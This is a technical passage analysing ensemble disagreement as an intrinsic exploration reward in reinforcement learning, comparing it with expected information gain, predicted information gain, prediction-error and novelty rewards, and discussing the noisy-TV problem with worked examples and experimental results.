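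Seung and colleagues' simplest example is a guessing game. The learner names numbers between 0 and 1 and hears each time whether the hidden number is higher or lower. Random guesses soon gain little information, because most of them fall outside the interval that still contains the hidden number. Once that interval is 0.01 long, a random guess gains 0.007 bits on average. With a committee of two, the learner draws two random numbers from the interval and guesses a number between them. By their formula, such a guess gains 0.82 bits on average at every stage. The error then falls exponentially with the number of questions, while with random guesses it falls only in inverse proportion. Most of the advantage comes from avoiding questions whose answers the learner already knows, since a random guess inside the interval would gain 0.72 bits.

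They found the same pattern for the perceptron, a simple linear classifier. In *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm*, Freund, Seung and colleagues later proved more generally that the error falls exponentially if every question chosen by a two-member committee yields at least some fixed amount of information.

Disagreement works well here because the teacher's answers contain no randomness, so all uncertainty about them is epistemic, and because the committee members are random draws from the rules that are still possible. Neither condition necessarily holds for a robot arm, since its outcomes may be partly random and its ensemble members are whatever networks the training happened to produce.

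### Disagreement as a variance

*Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* brought the idea into reinforcement learning. A world model predicts numbers rather than yes or no, so a variance takes the place of the split vote. If $f_k(s,a)$ is the next state that member $k$ predicts and $\bar f(s,a)$ is the average over all $K$ members, the intrinsic reward is

$$r(s,a) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \big\| f_k(s,a) - \bar f(s,a) \big\|^2.$$

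Sekar and colleagues divide by $K-1$ instead of $K$, which multiplies every reward by the same factor. Sancaktar and colleagues write the reward as the trace of a covariance matrix, $\operatorname{tr}(\operatorname{Cov}(\{f_k(s,a)\}))$. The trace is the sum of the matrix's diagonal, which contains the variance of each predicted number, so the two formulas agree.

Suppose three members predict that a pushed block will stop at (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 3), in centimetres. The average prediction is (1, 1), and the squared distances from it are 2, 5 and 5. Dividing their sum by $K-1 = 2$ gives a disagreement of 6. This equals the trace of the covariance matrix, whose diagonal entries are both 3. The trace leaves out the off-diagonal entries, both −1.5, which are negative because members that predict a larger first coordinate tend to predict a smaller second one.

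The reward compares the members' predictions with each other, not with the actual outcome. *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* also tested a reward based on the variance of the members' prediction errors, which did much worse on Atari games. Two members can have errors of the same size and still predict different things, for example if one expects the block to stop too far left and the other too far right.

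### The argument in four premises

In their work on the image-based agent Plan2Explore, Sekar and colleagues give the fullest argument that this variance approximates expected information gain. The argument has four premises, where $s'$ is the encoding of the next image and $\theta$ stands for the unknown parameters.

1. Expected information gain is total uncertainty minus aleatoric uncertainty: $I(s';\theta \mid s,a) = H(s' \mid s,a) - H(s' \mid \theta,s,a)$.
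2. The $K$ members, each with probability $1/K$, stand for everything the agent considers possible.
3. Each member predicts a Gaussian distribution with its own mean $\mu_k(s,a)$ and the same fixed variance $\sigma^2$. The aleatoric term is then the same for every action, and the agent only has to maximise the total entropy.
4. The total entropy is that of a mixture of $K$ Gaussians, which has no closed formula. It grows as the means move apart, so the variance of the means can replace it.

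The first premise is an identity. In Plan2Explore, $\theta$ refers to the weights of an ensemble of small networks that train alongside the world model and imitate its one-step predictions. The information gain is therefore about these weights, and only indirectly about the world model that the agent will use for tasks. The equal-noise premise fails wherever some outcomes are more random than others, which is the subject of the next section. The remaining two premises are approximations even when noise is uniform.

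Park and Levine (2023), in *Predictable MDP Abstraction for Unsupervised Model-Based RL*, reach the same reward by another route. They imagine a second next state $\hat s'$, drawn from a model with the same unknown parameters. The information that $s'$ provides about $\hat s'$ is the action's predicted information gain (PIG), which cannot exceed its expected information gain:

$$I(s';\theta) \;\ge\; I(s';\hat s') = H(\hat s') - H(\hat s' \mid s').$$

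They then assume that the last term hardly affects the choice of action, and replace $H(\hat s')$ with the variance of the members' means. They call the result a "simple (though crude)" estimator and warn that the assumption may fail where noise varies. With constant Gaussian noise, the assumption is mild. However uncertain the agent is, the last term can vary by at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2$, or 0.35 nats. (A *nat* is the unit of information for natural logarithms, equal to 1.44 bits.)

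A third argument replaces the mixture with a single Gaussian that has the mean and variance of the members' predictions. The entropy of a Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ is $\ln(\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma) + \tfrac12$, so more disagreement always means more entropy. *Ready Policy One* (Ball, Parker-Holder and colleagues, 2020) used this argument for predictions of the task reward rather than the next state, in an agent that pursues both reward and information. This approach avoids approximating the entropy of a mixture, but it assumes that the members' predictions follow a Gaussian distribution.

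### How well a few networks represent a posterior

If $K$ networks are treated as the whole posterior, the only uncertainty is which network is right, so no observation can provide more than $\ln K$ nats of information. For the five members of Plan2Explore, that limit is 1.61 nats, or 2.3 bits. The true information gain has no such limit. It exceeds 1.61 nats if the agent's uncertainty about an outcome is Gaussian and its variance is more than 24 times that of the noise. Disagreement is a variance and has no upper limit, so early in free play it may be a better guide than the exact information gain of the five-member mixture it is meant to approximate.

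Five members also give only a rough estimate of variance. Even if they were perfect draws from a Gaussian posterior, the estimated variance of a single predicted number would have a standard error of 71% of the true variance. Summing over many predicted numbers reduces this error, but only to the extent that the members' differences are independent from one number to another.

More members would help with both problems, but they would not correct for an unrepresentative sample of networks. Networks with the same architecture and similar training tend to fill gaps in the data in similar ways, so they can agree on a prediction that no data support. If a robot arm has pushed only light blocks, all five networks in its ensemble may predict that a heavy block will slide just as far.

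The opposite failure occurs when the networks are too simple. Suppose an outcome is the sum of two switches, each set to 0 or 1, but each network can take only one switch into account. Some networks will learn to predict the first switch plus 0.5, and others the second switch plus 0.5. When the first switch is on and the second is off, they predict 1.5 and 0.5, but the correct sum is 1. Both predictions are equally wrong, and more training data won't make either one better than the other. The networks therefore disagree forever, and the agent keeps expecting information it never receives. Sancaktar and colleagues acknowledge this when they write that disagreement should shrink with data if the predictors have enough capacity.

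#### Training affects the size of disagreement

Young shows how much an ensemble's spread depends on training. In one result, linear models with more weights than data points start from random weights of scale $\alpha$ and train until they fit the data exactly. The variance of their predictions for an input $x$ is then $\alpha^2\|P_N x\|^2$, where $\|P_N x\|$ is the length of the part of $x$ that lies in directions the data do not cover. If the true weights come from a Gaussian prior of scale $\tau$, the correct posterior variance is $\tau^2\|P_N x\|^2$. The ensemble's variance is therefore off by a factor of $(\alpha/\tau)^2$, where $\alpha$ is chosen by the programmer. In simulations with 60 weights and 20 data points, ensembles of 256 members matched the variance formula with a median error of 1.9%.

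This is a serious problem for anyone who needs to know the amount of uncertainty, for instance to decide whether a robot may proceed, but it matters much less for exploration. Because the factor is the same for every input, the ensemble still ranks inputs correctly by uncertainty, and an agent that only compares actions would make the same choices as with the true posterior. However, the theorem covers linear models, and nothing guarantees a constant factor in a deep network.

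Young's other result is more damaging but applies less directly. It uses the earlier example of a learner that sees only coin flips in one place, while a hidden bit controls the outcomes in another. In the noisy version, the outcome at the second place matches the bit 90% of the time, and the epistemic uncertainty is 0.368 nats. Ensembles of eight small networks estimated it at 0.231 nats after brief training and 0.00035 nats after long training. By then, all eight networks gave the two outcomes equal probability, which is the best prediction for a learner that does not know the bit. Proper posterior samples would have disagreed, because about half would have given one outcome a 90% probability and the rest would have given the other outcome 90%.

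The collapse occurs because these networks learn from many simulated worlds, some with the bit at 0 and some at 1, and so learn the average. An exploring agent trains its ensemble on a single world. Until it visits the second place, its training does not determine the predictions there, and the random starting weights can keep the members' predictions different. Young notes that a known remedy brings ensembles closer to the posterior by drawing the starting weights from the prior and anchoring each member to them during training. The disagreement agents discussed here use ordinary training instead.

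#### Members can become too similar

Members of an ensemble may also disagree less as each one gets larger. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, found that epistemic uncertainty shrank as networks became wider, across models ranging from small networks to large image classifiers. He suggests that a wide network behaves like an average of many smaller ones. Averages vary less than the things they average, so two wide networks can agree closely even where the small networks inside them do not. He recovered some of the lost uncertainty by splitting large networks into diverse parts, which supports this explanation.

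*Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports a similar collapse in networks that represent their input as linked objects. Separately trained members learned nearly the same function. They still agreed when the test data differed from the training data and errors grew, and using an ensemble on that data improved the fit of the predicted probabilities by less than 3%. Sancaktar and colleagues' arm uses networks of this type, so it could have the same problem. But its ensemble members disagree enough during free play to lead it to the blocks, and the collapse may depend on the kind of data.

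The prediction target can also make members too similar. In *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) measured the variance across networks that predict future returns instead of next states. The variance was around $10^{-7}$, far too small to serve as a reward, so they used visit counts instead. Networks that predict returns learn partly from their own estimates, and in this kind of ensemble those shared targets tend to make the members' predictions similar. World models avoid this particular problem because they learn from observed next states.

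#### Tests on learned world models

Members can also make the same mistakes, which their disagreement doesn't reveal. In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) studied three world models for a task in which a disc pushes a T-shaped block. All three predict codes from the same fixed image encoder. For predictions one step ahead under familiar conditions, disagreement tracked the error in the block's position fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.56 (1 means two measures put all cases in the same order, and 0 means their orders are unrelated). They then changed the simulated world.

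| Change | Error in the block's position | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | 2.79 times as large | 0.77 times as large |
| Higher friction between disc and block | 1.45 times as large | 1.07 times as large |
| Sudden shove, at the moment it happens | 11.2 times as large | Unchanged |

The models could not have predicted the shove, but two steps later, when their input images showed the displaced block, they disagreed less than they did without the shove. A change in lighting, which did not affect the physics, raised disagreement more than any change in friction. Khan and Šiljak traced the problem to what the models had learned to use. Each model receives the disc's speed directly and largely ignores how the block responded to earlier pushes, which is what would reveal a slippery floor. New starting weights would not help, because all the members largely ignore this information.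 The ensemble was small and had received far less training than the original model, but the fully trained original also ignored the block's response.

An exploring agent would add pushes on the slippery floor to its data if it went there, but disagreement would give it no reason to go.

Exploration depends most on how disagreement behaves far from the training data, and the evidence on this is mixed. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) tested five models of a simulated running robot. The rank correlation between disagreement and prediction error was 0.68 near the training data but 0.03 in states reached by random behaviour, so disagreement gave almost no indication of which unfamiliar states had the largest errors. It might still distinguish unfamiliar states from familiar ones, which would be enough to lead an agent to unfamiliar states but not to help it choose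 among them.

Vakalis also partly defends disagreement, which was the best measure tested in two other families of world models, although its quality varied greatly between models. Ranking errors by disagreement gave correlations of 0.78 and 0.42, while ranking them by distance from the training data gave only 0.52 and 0.14. Combining the two measures by a rule that had worked for the first family gave a slightly worse ranking than disagreement alone.

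Disagreement can miss errors in longer predictions. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) examined the type of world model that Plan2Explore uses. Disagreement captured uncertainty about single steps, but imagined rollouts tended to drift back to familiar states, where the ensemble members agreed again even though the rollout no longer matched what would really happen.

The title of *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026), which tests a world model for robots, could also describe Young's linear result. But even the ranking can be hard to confirm with little data. On four held-out trajectories, the ranking of the model's one-step-ahead uncertainty estimates looked like chance, with a positive correlation in only 23 of 45 predicted dimensions.

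*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) supports using ordinary ensembles. It separates the variation between networks into a part due to random training and a part due to which data happened to be in the sample. Training randomness was the larger part across a range of deep learning tasks. An ensemble trained on the same data in different orders omits the smaller part, so skipping the bootstrap may make little difference. But this account measures how much the result would change if someone repeated the training, which differs from what a Bayesian learner would still consider possible.

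Most of these tests compare disagreement with prediction error, because nobody knows the true epistemic uncertainty of a large network. An ensemble member can be right by luck where it has no data, so even a perfect measure of epistemic uncertainty would not track error exactly. On balance, the evidence supports using disagreement to rank actions close to the data the agent has already seen. The evidence is much weaker for treating disagreement as an amount of information, or for trusting its ranking far from that data.

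### Variance in place of entropy

Even if the members are an adequate posterior, the variance of their means differs from the information gain. Suppose two members predict $+d$ and $-d$ for one number, each with noise of variance 1. The outcome can reveal at most which member is right, a gain of $\ln 2 = 0.69$ nats.

| $d$ | Variance of the means | Expected information gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|
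| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.69 |

At $d = 2$, the two predictions overlap so little that one observation nearly always shows which member is right. Increasing $d$ to 10 multiplies the variance by 25 but adds only 0.06 nats of information gain.

With two members, variance ranks actions in the same order as information gain, but with more members it may not. Suppose that for one action four members predict 0 and the fifth predicts 25. The variance is 100, but the outcome can only show whether the outlier was right, for an average gain of 0.50 nats. For another action, the five members predict −10, −5, 0, 5 and 10. The variance is only 50, yet the outcome will almost certainly single out one member, for a gain of about 1.58 nats. An agent that follows disagreement takes the first action and learns about a third as much as it would from the second. One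 badly trained member can therefore lead the agent to a place where the others already agree.

### Three measures for one Gaussian prediction

Exact formulas exist when the agent's uncertainty is Gaussian. Suppose an action's outcome is an unknown mean plus random noise. The agent's posterior over the mean is Gaussian with variance $v$, and the noise is Gaussian with variance $s$. As the number of ensemble members drawn from this posterior grows, their disagreement approaches $v$.

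The entropy of a Gaussian with variance $V$ is $\tfrac12\ln(2\pi e V)$. The outcome has variance $v+s$ before the agent knows the mean, and $s$ afterwards. The expected information gain is the difference between the two entropies:

$$\mathrm{EIG} = \tfrac12\ln\big(2\pi e(v+s)\big) - \tfrac12\ln(2\pi e s) = \tfrac12\ln\!\left(1+\frac{v}{s}\right).$$

For PIG, imagine that the agent tries the action twice. Both outcomes have variance $v+s$. They have the same unknown mean but separate noise, so their covariance is $v$ and their correlation is $r = v/(v+s)$. The mutual information of two Gaussian variables with correlation $r$ gives

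$$\mathrm{PIG} = -\tfrac12\ln(1-r^2).$$

With the noise variance fixed at $s = 1$, the three measures compare as follows.

| Disagreement $v$ | Expected information gain (nats) | PIG (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.048 | 0.004 |
| 1 | 0.347 | 0.144 |
| 10 | 1.199 | 0.876 |
| 100 | 2.308 | 1.963 |

All three rise together, so at constant noise they rank actions identically. An agent that looks one step ahead would behave the same way with any of them. Their sizes differ, which matters when a planner adds up rewards over several steps. Caron and colleagues note that the total entropy of the prediction also follows expected information gain closely under constant noise, but departs from it when noise varies between states.

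The rankings agree for one predicted number but can differ for several, and a robot's next state has many. Suppose it has two, each with noise variance 1. One action leaves a variance of 4 in the first number and none in the second, while another leaves an independent variance of 1.5 in each. Disagreement is 4 for the first action and 3 for the second. Expected information gain is higher for the second action, at 0.92 nats against 0.80, because uncertainty spread over two numbers gives a larger expected gain than the same amount concentrated in one. PIG, like disagreement, is higher for the first action, at 0.51 nats against 0.45.

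Correlations between the numbers matter too. When the gripper holds a block, uncertainty about where the gripper will go is also uncertainty about where the block will go. The trace counts this shared uncertainty twice, although one observation of either object would remove most of it.

These discrepancies shrink when the members' predictions differ by much less than the assumed noise. Expected information gain is then approximately the disagreement divided by $2\sigma^2$, regardless of the number of members, the arrangement of their predictions or any correlations. In the table above, this rule gives 0.05 for a disagreement of 0.1, and the exact value is 0.048. This is the best case for the fourth premise, because disagreement divided by $2\sigma^2$ approximates the size of the information gains as well as their ranking.

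Whether an agent is in this favorable range depends on $\sigma$, which in practice nobody measures. Plan2Explore's members train on squared error, which corresponds to a noise variance of 1 in the image code's units. Since a nearly deterministic simulator has little real randomness, this variance acts as a tolerance that sets how far apart two predictions must be before one observation can distinguish them. The choice of units also affects disagreement itself. If the arm recorded positions in millimetres instead of metres, their contribution to the trace would grow by a factor of a million relative to that of the angles.

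### What "related to predicted information gain" means

Sancaktar and colleagues write that their approach is "more related to predicted information gain" because their agent can predict its uncertainty about states it has not visited. They are comparing it with retrospective rewards, such as the bonus in VIME. Disagreement and predicted information gain both need only the current state, a candidate action and what the agent has learned so far, so the arm can evaluate a push it has never made.

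Disagreement and predicted information gain (PIG) are related, but their formulas differ. PIG measures how far one more observation would move the agent's predictions. Disagreement measures how far apart the models' current predictions are. It involves no update, so it doesn't measure how much one more observation would bring those predictions together.

Expected information gain can also be computed in advance, and when disagreement is small, it matches disagreement more closely than PIG does. Expected information gain is then proportional to disagreement, while PIG is proportional to the square of disagreement, at $\tfrac12(v/s)^2$. If the disagreement about a push falls by half, expected information gain falls by about half and PIG by about three quarters. Little and Sommer's theorem, which equates PIG with the expected improvement in the agent's predictions, therefore does not apply to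 disagreement.

### A closer measure: the divergence between members

An agent with an ensemble can get closer to expected information gain without much extra computation. Shyam, Jaśkowski and Gomez (2018), in *Model-Based Active Exploration*, introduced an agent called MAX that compares the members' whole predicted distributions rather than only their means. They show that an action's expected information gain equals the *Jensen-Shannon divergence* between the next-state distributions of all the models that the agent considers possible. For $K$ equally probable members with distributions $p_k$, this is

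$$\mathrm{JSD} = H\!\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_k p_k\right) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k H(p_k),$$

the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the predictions. It is Sekar and colleagues' first two premises in a single formula. If the environment has a finite number of states, the agent can compute it exactly, with no need for equal noise or for a variance in place of an entropy.

For continuous states, the entropy of a mixture of Gaussians is again the obstacle. MAX replaces ordinary entropy with the *quadratic Rényi entropy*, $H_2(p) = -\ln\int p(x)^2\,dx$, which does have a closed formula for such mixtures. The result is the *Jensen-Rényi divergence*. When every member predicts one number with the same variance $\sigma^2$, it simplifies to

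$$-\ln\left[\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{i,j}\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\mu_i-\mu_j)^2}{4\sigma^2}\right)\right].$$

Each term compares two members. It is 1 if they agree and close to 0 if their predictions are many noise widths apart, so moving them further apart has almost no further effect. For the two members at $\pm d$, the divergence is 0.38 at $d = 1$, 0.67 at $d = 2$ and 0.69 at $d = 10$, close to the expected information gains of 0.34, 0.63 and 0.69. The divergence also corrects the mistake about the outlier, because the action with one member at 25 scores only 0.39, while the action with five evenly spaced predictions scores 1.61. For small differences, the divergence also reduces to the variance divided by $2\sigma^2$.

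Flaws in the ensemble make the divergence a worse estimate of information gain. With equal variances, the divergence cannot exceed $\ln K$ for an ensemble of $K$ models, and it is zero wherever all the models make the same wrong prediction.

The general formula also allows each member to predict its own variance, which helps separate noisy outcomes from unfamiliar ones. Shyam and colleagues made little use of this in their continuous environments. They worried that in a deterministic world the agent would waste effort on tiny differences between predicted variances, so they moved each variance 90% of the way to a fixed upper limit. Their members therefore had nearly equal noise, much like those of Plan2Explore.

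In a maze for a simulated four-legged robot, MAX explored faster than a version that used the variance of predicted trajectories, and both beat agents with retrospective rewards. Sekar and colleagues later adapted MAX to images and reported better results with plain disagreement. A measure closer to expected information gain in theory does not necessarily lead to better exploration, because the results also depend on the quality of the ensemble and the planner.

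## Randomness that cannot be learned: disagreement compared with prediction error and novelty

The argument for disagreement assumes that every outcome is equally noisy. A maze containing a television that shows a new random image at every step violates this assumption. An agent cannot learn to predict the next image, so it soon has nothing left to learn from the screen, but it may stay there anyway if it rewards itself for surprise.

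This *noisy-TV problem* is the standard test of whether an intrinsic reward can distinguish randomness from lack of knowledge. *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young et al., 2021) traces it to 1991, when Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed prediction errors as a reward and the problem soon appeared in random environments. In a harder version, the agent has a remote control and can call up a new random image at any time.

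### What each reward is worth in front of the screen

Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, compared disagreement with the main alternatives. The best-known *prediction-error reward* is the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM), which compares the predicted and actual codes of the next state:

$$r^{\mathrm{ICM}} = \tfrac12\big\|\hat f(\phi(s),a) - \phi(s')\big\|^2.$$

Here $\phi$ turns a state into a code, and $\hat f$ predicts the next code. To train $\phi$, another network predicts the agent's action from the codes of two successive states, so the code mostly keeps what helps to identify the action. A television that runs by itself does not help with this, so the code can leave it out. If the agent has a remote control, however, a change of image shows that it pressed the button. The code then keeps part of the screen, and the random images cause prediction errors again.

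*Random network distillation* (RND) measures how unfamiliar a state is. It uses a network $g$ with random weights that never change, and trains a second network $\hat g$ to reproduce its output on the states the agent visits:

$$r^{\mathrm{RND}} = \|\hat g(s') - g(s')\|^2.$$

RND's error is small for states that resemble its training data. RND does not predict future states, so an unpredictable transition does not in itself raise the reward.

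*Count-based* rewards also measure novelty. A common form is $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of visits to a state. Active Pre-Training (APT) uses an *entropy-based* reward, $\log(1 + d)$, where $d$ is a state's average distance to its nearest neighbours among other recent states.

Suppose the screen has 1,000 pixels, and each takes a new random brightness with variance 1 at every visit. A simple model predicts each pixel's average brightness so far, and the members of an ensemble do the same with resampled data. The table's rows use different units, so only the change from left to right matters.

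| Reward | After 10 visits | After 10,000 visits |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error, per pixel | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| Count-based, counting visits to the place | 0.32 | 0.01 |
| Count-based, counting each exact image | 1 | 1 |
| Distance to the most similar earlier image | About 43 | About 41 |
| RND, given the agent's position | Falling | Near zero |
| RND, given the image | High | High, unless $\hat g$ has learned to imitate $g$ on new images |
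| Disagreement, per pixel | 0.1 | 0.0001 |

Prediction error never falls below the variance of the noise. The novelty rewards fade if they depend on where the agent is, but not if they depend on what it sees. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) tests both cases in a 30-by-30 grid whose right half shows random pixels. One RND agent receives its row and column, and another receives the pixels.

Familiar observations can also be unpredictable. If the television showed only 30 pictures in random order, each picture would become familiar, so the bonuses from RND and image counts would fade. Prediction error would persist, because the agent still could not predict which picture came next.

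Mavor-Parker and colleagues note that counting has reliably avoided noisy televisions in small grid worlds, but it is impractical when almost every state is unique. A noisy television can also distract an RND agent without trapping it. In an experiment from *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), an RND agent spent two to four times as long in the room with the television as an agent that learns to reach a given goal. Yet the television lowered the RND agent's success rate by only about 11%, compared with 8% for the other agent. The RND agent covered 91% of the states and the other agent 36%, but these states include ones that differ only in the noise, so high coverage can be a sign of distraction.

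### Why disagreement fades

The members of an ensemble usually train on squared error. If a pixel's next brightness is a random number $x$ and a member predicts $f$, the expected error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x-f)^2\big] = \mathrm{Var}(x) + \big(\mathbb{E}[x]-f\big)^2.$$

The member can change only the second term, which is zero when $f$ equals the mean. With enough data, every member therefore learns to predict the same average image, a uniform grey, whatever weights it started from. Their predictions don't match any actual image, but they agree with each other.

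Mavor-Parker and colleagues use a standard result that splits a model's expected error into three parts. *Noise* is the randomness of the outcome, *bias* is the error that would remain in the average of models trained on different data, and *variance* is how much those models differ from one another. More data reduces the variance, so an exploring agent should seek variance. A prediction-error reward includes all three parts, while disagreement estimates only the variance.

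The disagreement figures in the table are too low, because a world model also receives the current image as input. The ensemble members have to learn that none of the 1,000 pixels helps to predict the next image. For a linear model with $p$ irrelevant inputs, the variance of the predictions is about $p/n$ times the noise variance once the number of visits $n$ is much larger than $p$. With 1,000 pixels and 10,000 visits, disagreement would be about 0.1 per pixel instead of 0.0001. Disagreement still fades, but the agent may spend a long time at the screen first. Expected information gain would also remain high, because the agent would still have to learn that the pixels are irrelevant.

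### The experiments of 2019

*Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* reports three tests of this argument, all with five-member ensembles. In the first, which uses MNIST images of handwritten digits, a 0 always leads to another 0, while a 1 leads to a random digit from 2 to 9. Once a model has seen enough examples, a good intrinsic reward should be about equal in both cases. Disagreement fell almost to zero for both, while the prediction-error reward stayed higher for the random transitions. The agent makes no choices in this test, so it evaluates the reward but not exploration.

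In the second test, an agent had to find a fixed target in a three-dimensional maze built with the Unity game engine. It received a reward of 1 for reaching the target, in addition to its intrinsic reward. Disagreement and prediction error did about equally well in the original maze, but disagreement did better when the researchers added a television with a remote control.

The third test used Atari games with "sticky" actions, where at each step the game was equally likely to carry out the agent's chosen action or repeat the previous one. Disagreement outperformed the earlier methods, although it started slightly more slowly in Pong. A version that measured disagreement with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a single network, did worse than the ensemble. This test shows that disagreement tolerates randomness spread throughout a game, but the games had no single source of randomness,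 like the television, where an agent could get stuck.

### The same test in 2026

Joseph and colleagues ran a more demanding comparison of seven agents that differed only in their intrinsic reward. All seven used the same type of world model and learned from images without any task reward. Two of the rewards, Plan2Explore's disagreement reward and conditional information gain (CIG), came directly from a five-member ensemble. CIG discounts disagreement that earlier steps of the same imagined rollout already cover.

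Three of the tasks came from MiniGrid, a set of grid worlds with a new layout in every episode. The tasks were to cross seven rooms, fetch a key to open a locked room, and get past doors that were locked and blocked, with keys hidden in boxes. Joseph and colleagues counted how often each agent happened to complete the task while exploring. In the noisy versions, the "drop" action was useless for the task but randomly changed the colours of the floor or, in the seven-room task, the colour of an orb. Each agent could therefore trigger a new random change in what it saw at any time.

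With this distraction, ICM, RND, APT and E3B (which rewards states unlike those earlier in the episode) almost stopped succeeding on all three tasks. Only CIG and Plan2Explore kept succeeding, and CIG did so more often. Without the distraction, APT had completed the hardest task about twice as often as CIG.

A seventh reward, the product of E3B and Plan2Explore's disagreement, also collapsed, probably because each new floor colour raised the novelty factor enough to outweigh the low disagreement. An ensemble is therefore not enough to protect an agent if another part of the reward responds to noise.

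The results were less clear in two continuous-control tasks. In AntMaze, a simulated four-legged robot explores a maze, and one component of its action changed the colours of the walls. Joseph and colleagues describe both CIG and Plan2Explore as immune to such noise "by construction". CIG kept nearly all its coverage of the maze, but Plan2Explore lost some. ICM, RND, APT and E3B barely got beyond the start. For RND, APT and E3B, this is weak evidence that noise hurt exploration, because they had also stalled early in the maze without it.

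In the other task, a robot arm pressed buttons on a three-by-three board, and the centre button also changed the robot's colours. CIG, Plan2Explore and RND all kept most of their coverage. The product of E3B and disagreement did better with the noise than without it and beat every other method, which Joseph and colleagues could not explain. Noise may have done less harm here because the centre button is part of the puzzle, so an agent that presses it to see new colours also changes the board.

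*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) provides stronger evidence that ensembles are not immune to unlearnable randomness. In its experiments, agents explored the positions and speeds of an underpowered car in a valley. In the noisy version, an extra action froze the car and replaced the observation with random numbers.

| Reward | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement | 91% | 61% |
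| Prediction error with ICM's codes | 91% | 13% |
| RND | 46% | 28% |
| Learning progress, their own method | 77% | 67% |

Disagreement lost a third of its coverage, far less than prediction error with ICM's codes lost. Some of that loss may occur because the car stands still whenever the agent uses the extra action, even by accident, rather than because the agent is attracted to noise. Learning progress's lead over disagreement in the noisy version is also small, given that the experiment had five runs and the standard deviation for learning progress was 15 percentage points.

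### Equal lessons, unequal rewards

Disagreement fades in front of the television, but how quickly it fades depends on how noisy the screen is. Suppose an agent has visited a place $n$ times, and the outcomes there have a fixed mean and a noise variance of $\sigma^2$. Each member of an ensemble trained on resampled data predicts the average of its own sample, so the variance of these averages, and hence the disagreement, is about $\sigma^2/n$. An agent with no prior knowledge of the mean has the same uncertainty about it. Put $v = \sigma^2/n$ and $s = \sigma^2$ into the Gaussian formula for expected information gain, and the noise cancels:

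$$\tfrac12\ln\!\left(1+\frac{\sigma^2/n}{\sigma^2}\right) = \tfrac12\ln\!\left(1+\frac1n\right) \approx \frac{1}{2n}.$$

Suppose an agent has visited two places 100 times each, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 at the first and 10 at the second. One more visit provides 0.005 nats of information at either place, but disagreement is 0.01 at the first and 1 at the second. The agent therefore receives 100 times the reward at the noisier place for the same amount of information, and disagreement there will not fall to 0.01 until the agent has visited it 10,000 times.

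An agent that always chose the place with higher disagreement would make about 99% of its visits to the noisier place, which would keep disagreement roughly equal at the two. An agent rewarded for expected information gain would divide its visits evenly. So disagreement is immune to noise only in the limit, where the reward vanishes at both places. Until then, noise affects how the agent chooses between places it partly knows.

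This preference makes sense when the agent must know both means to the same absolute accuracy, because that takes 100 times as many visits to the noisier place.

The level at which disagreement settles also depends on training. The five members of Joseph and colleagues' ensemble all learn from the same data, without resampling. If each one found the exact best fit, they would soon agree about the mean, however noisy the outcomes. But training in small steps keeps disturbing the fit. Suppose each step moves a member's prediction a fraction $\alpha$ of the way toward a randomly chosen outcome. The prediction then keeps fluctuating around the mean with variance $\alpha\sigma^2/(2-\alpha)$. If $\alpha = 0.01$ and the members draw outcomes in different orders, disagreement levels off at about $0.005\,\sigma^2$, the value that resampled members would reach after 200 visits. More data would not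 reduce it further unless the steps also became smaller.

### Correcting for noise

One remedy is to predict the noise and subtract it from the error. Mavor-Parker and colleagues' *aleatoric mapping agent* (AMA) has a network with two outputs, one for the mean of the next observation and one for its noise variance $\hat\sigma^2$. For each predicted number, its reward is

$$(s' - \hat s')^2 - \eta\,\hat\sigma^2,$$

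where $\eta$ sets the strength of the correction. In MiniGrid, this agent explored about as well as one with a plain prediction-error reward when there was no television. When they added a television that the agent could control, only AMA explored much of the environment.

Subtracting the noise variance $\sigma^2$ from the squared error stops the agent from being rewarded indefinitely for randomness, but noisier transitions still earn more until they are learned. After $n$ visits, the expected squared error is $\sigma^2 + \sigma^2/n$. Subtracting the noise exactly leaves $\sigma^2/n$, which equals the disagreement and is also proportional to the noise variance. The estimate of the noise variance must also be very accurate, because after ten visits a 10% error in it is as large as the useful signal. Hou and colleagues found that AMA temporarily favoured random transitions in a noisy MNIST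 test, and that its rewards took about 400 steps to settle near zero, compared with about 150 for their own method.

The alternative is to divide by the noise. *MaxInfoRL* (Sukhija, Coros and colleagues, 2024) adds up $\ln(1+v_j/\sigma^2)$ over all predicted numbers, where $v_j$ is the disagreement about number $j$. This is the Gaussian formula without the factor of one half, which does not affect the ranking. The method uses the same $\sigma^2$ everywhere, so the logarithm limits the effect of very large disagreements but does not correct for differences in noise between places. That correction requires a separate noise estimate for each place. CIG has the same limitation because it estimates one noise level from the average prediction error over all its training data.

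| Reward after 100 visits | Noise with standard deviation 1 | Noise with standard deviation 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 1.01 | 101 |
| Prediction error minus the exact noise variance | 0.01 | 1 |
| Disagreement | 0.01 | 1 |
| Gaussian formula, noise variance of 1 assumed at both | 0.005 | 0.35 |
| Gaussian formula, correct noise variance at each | 0.005 | 0.005 |

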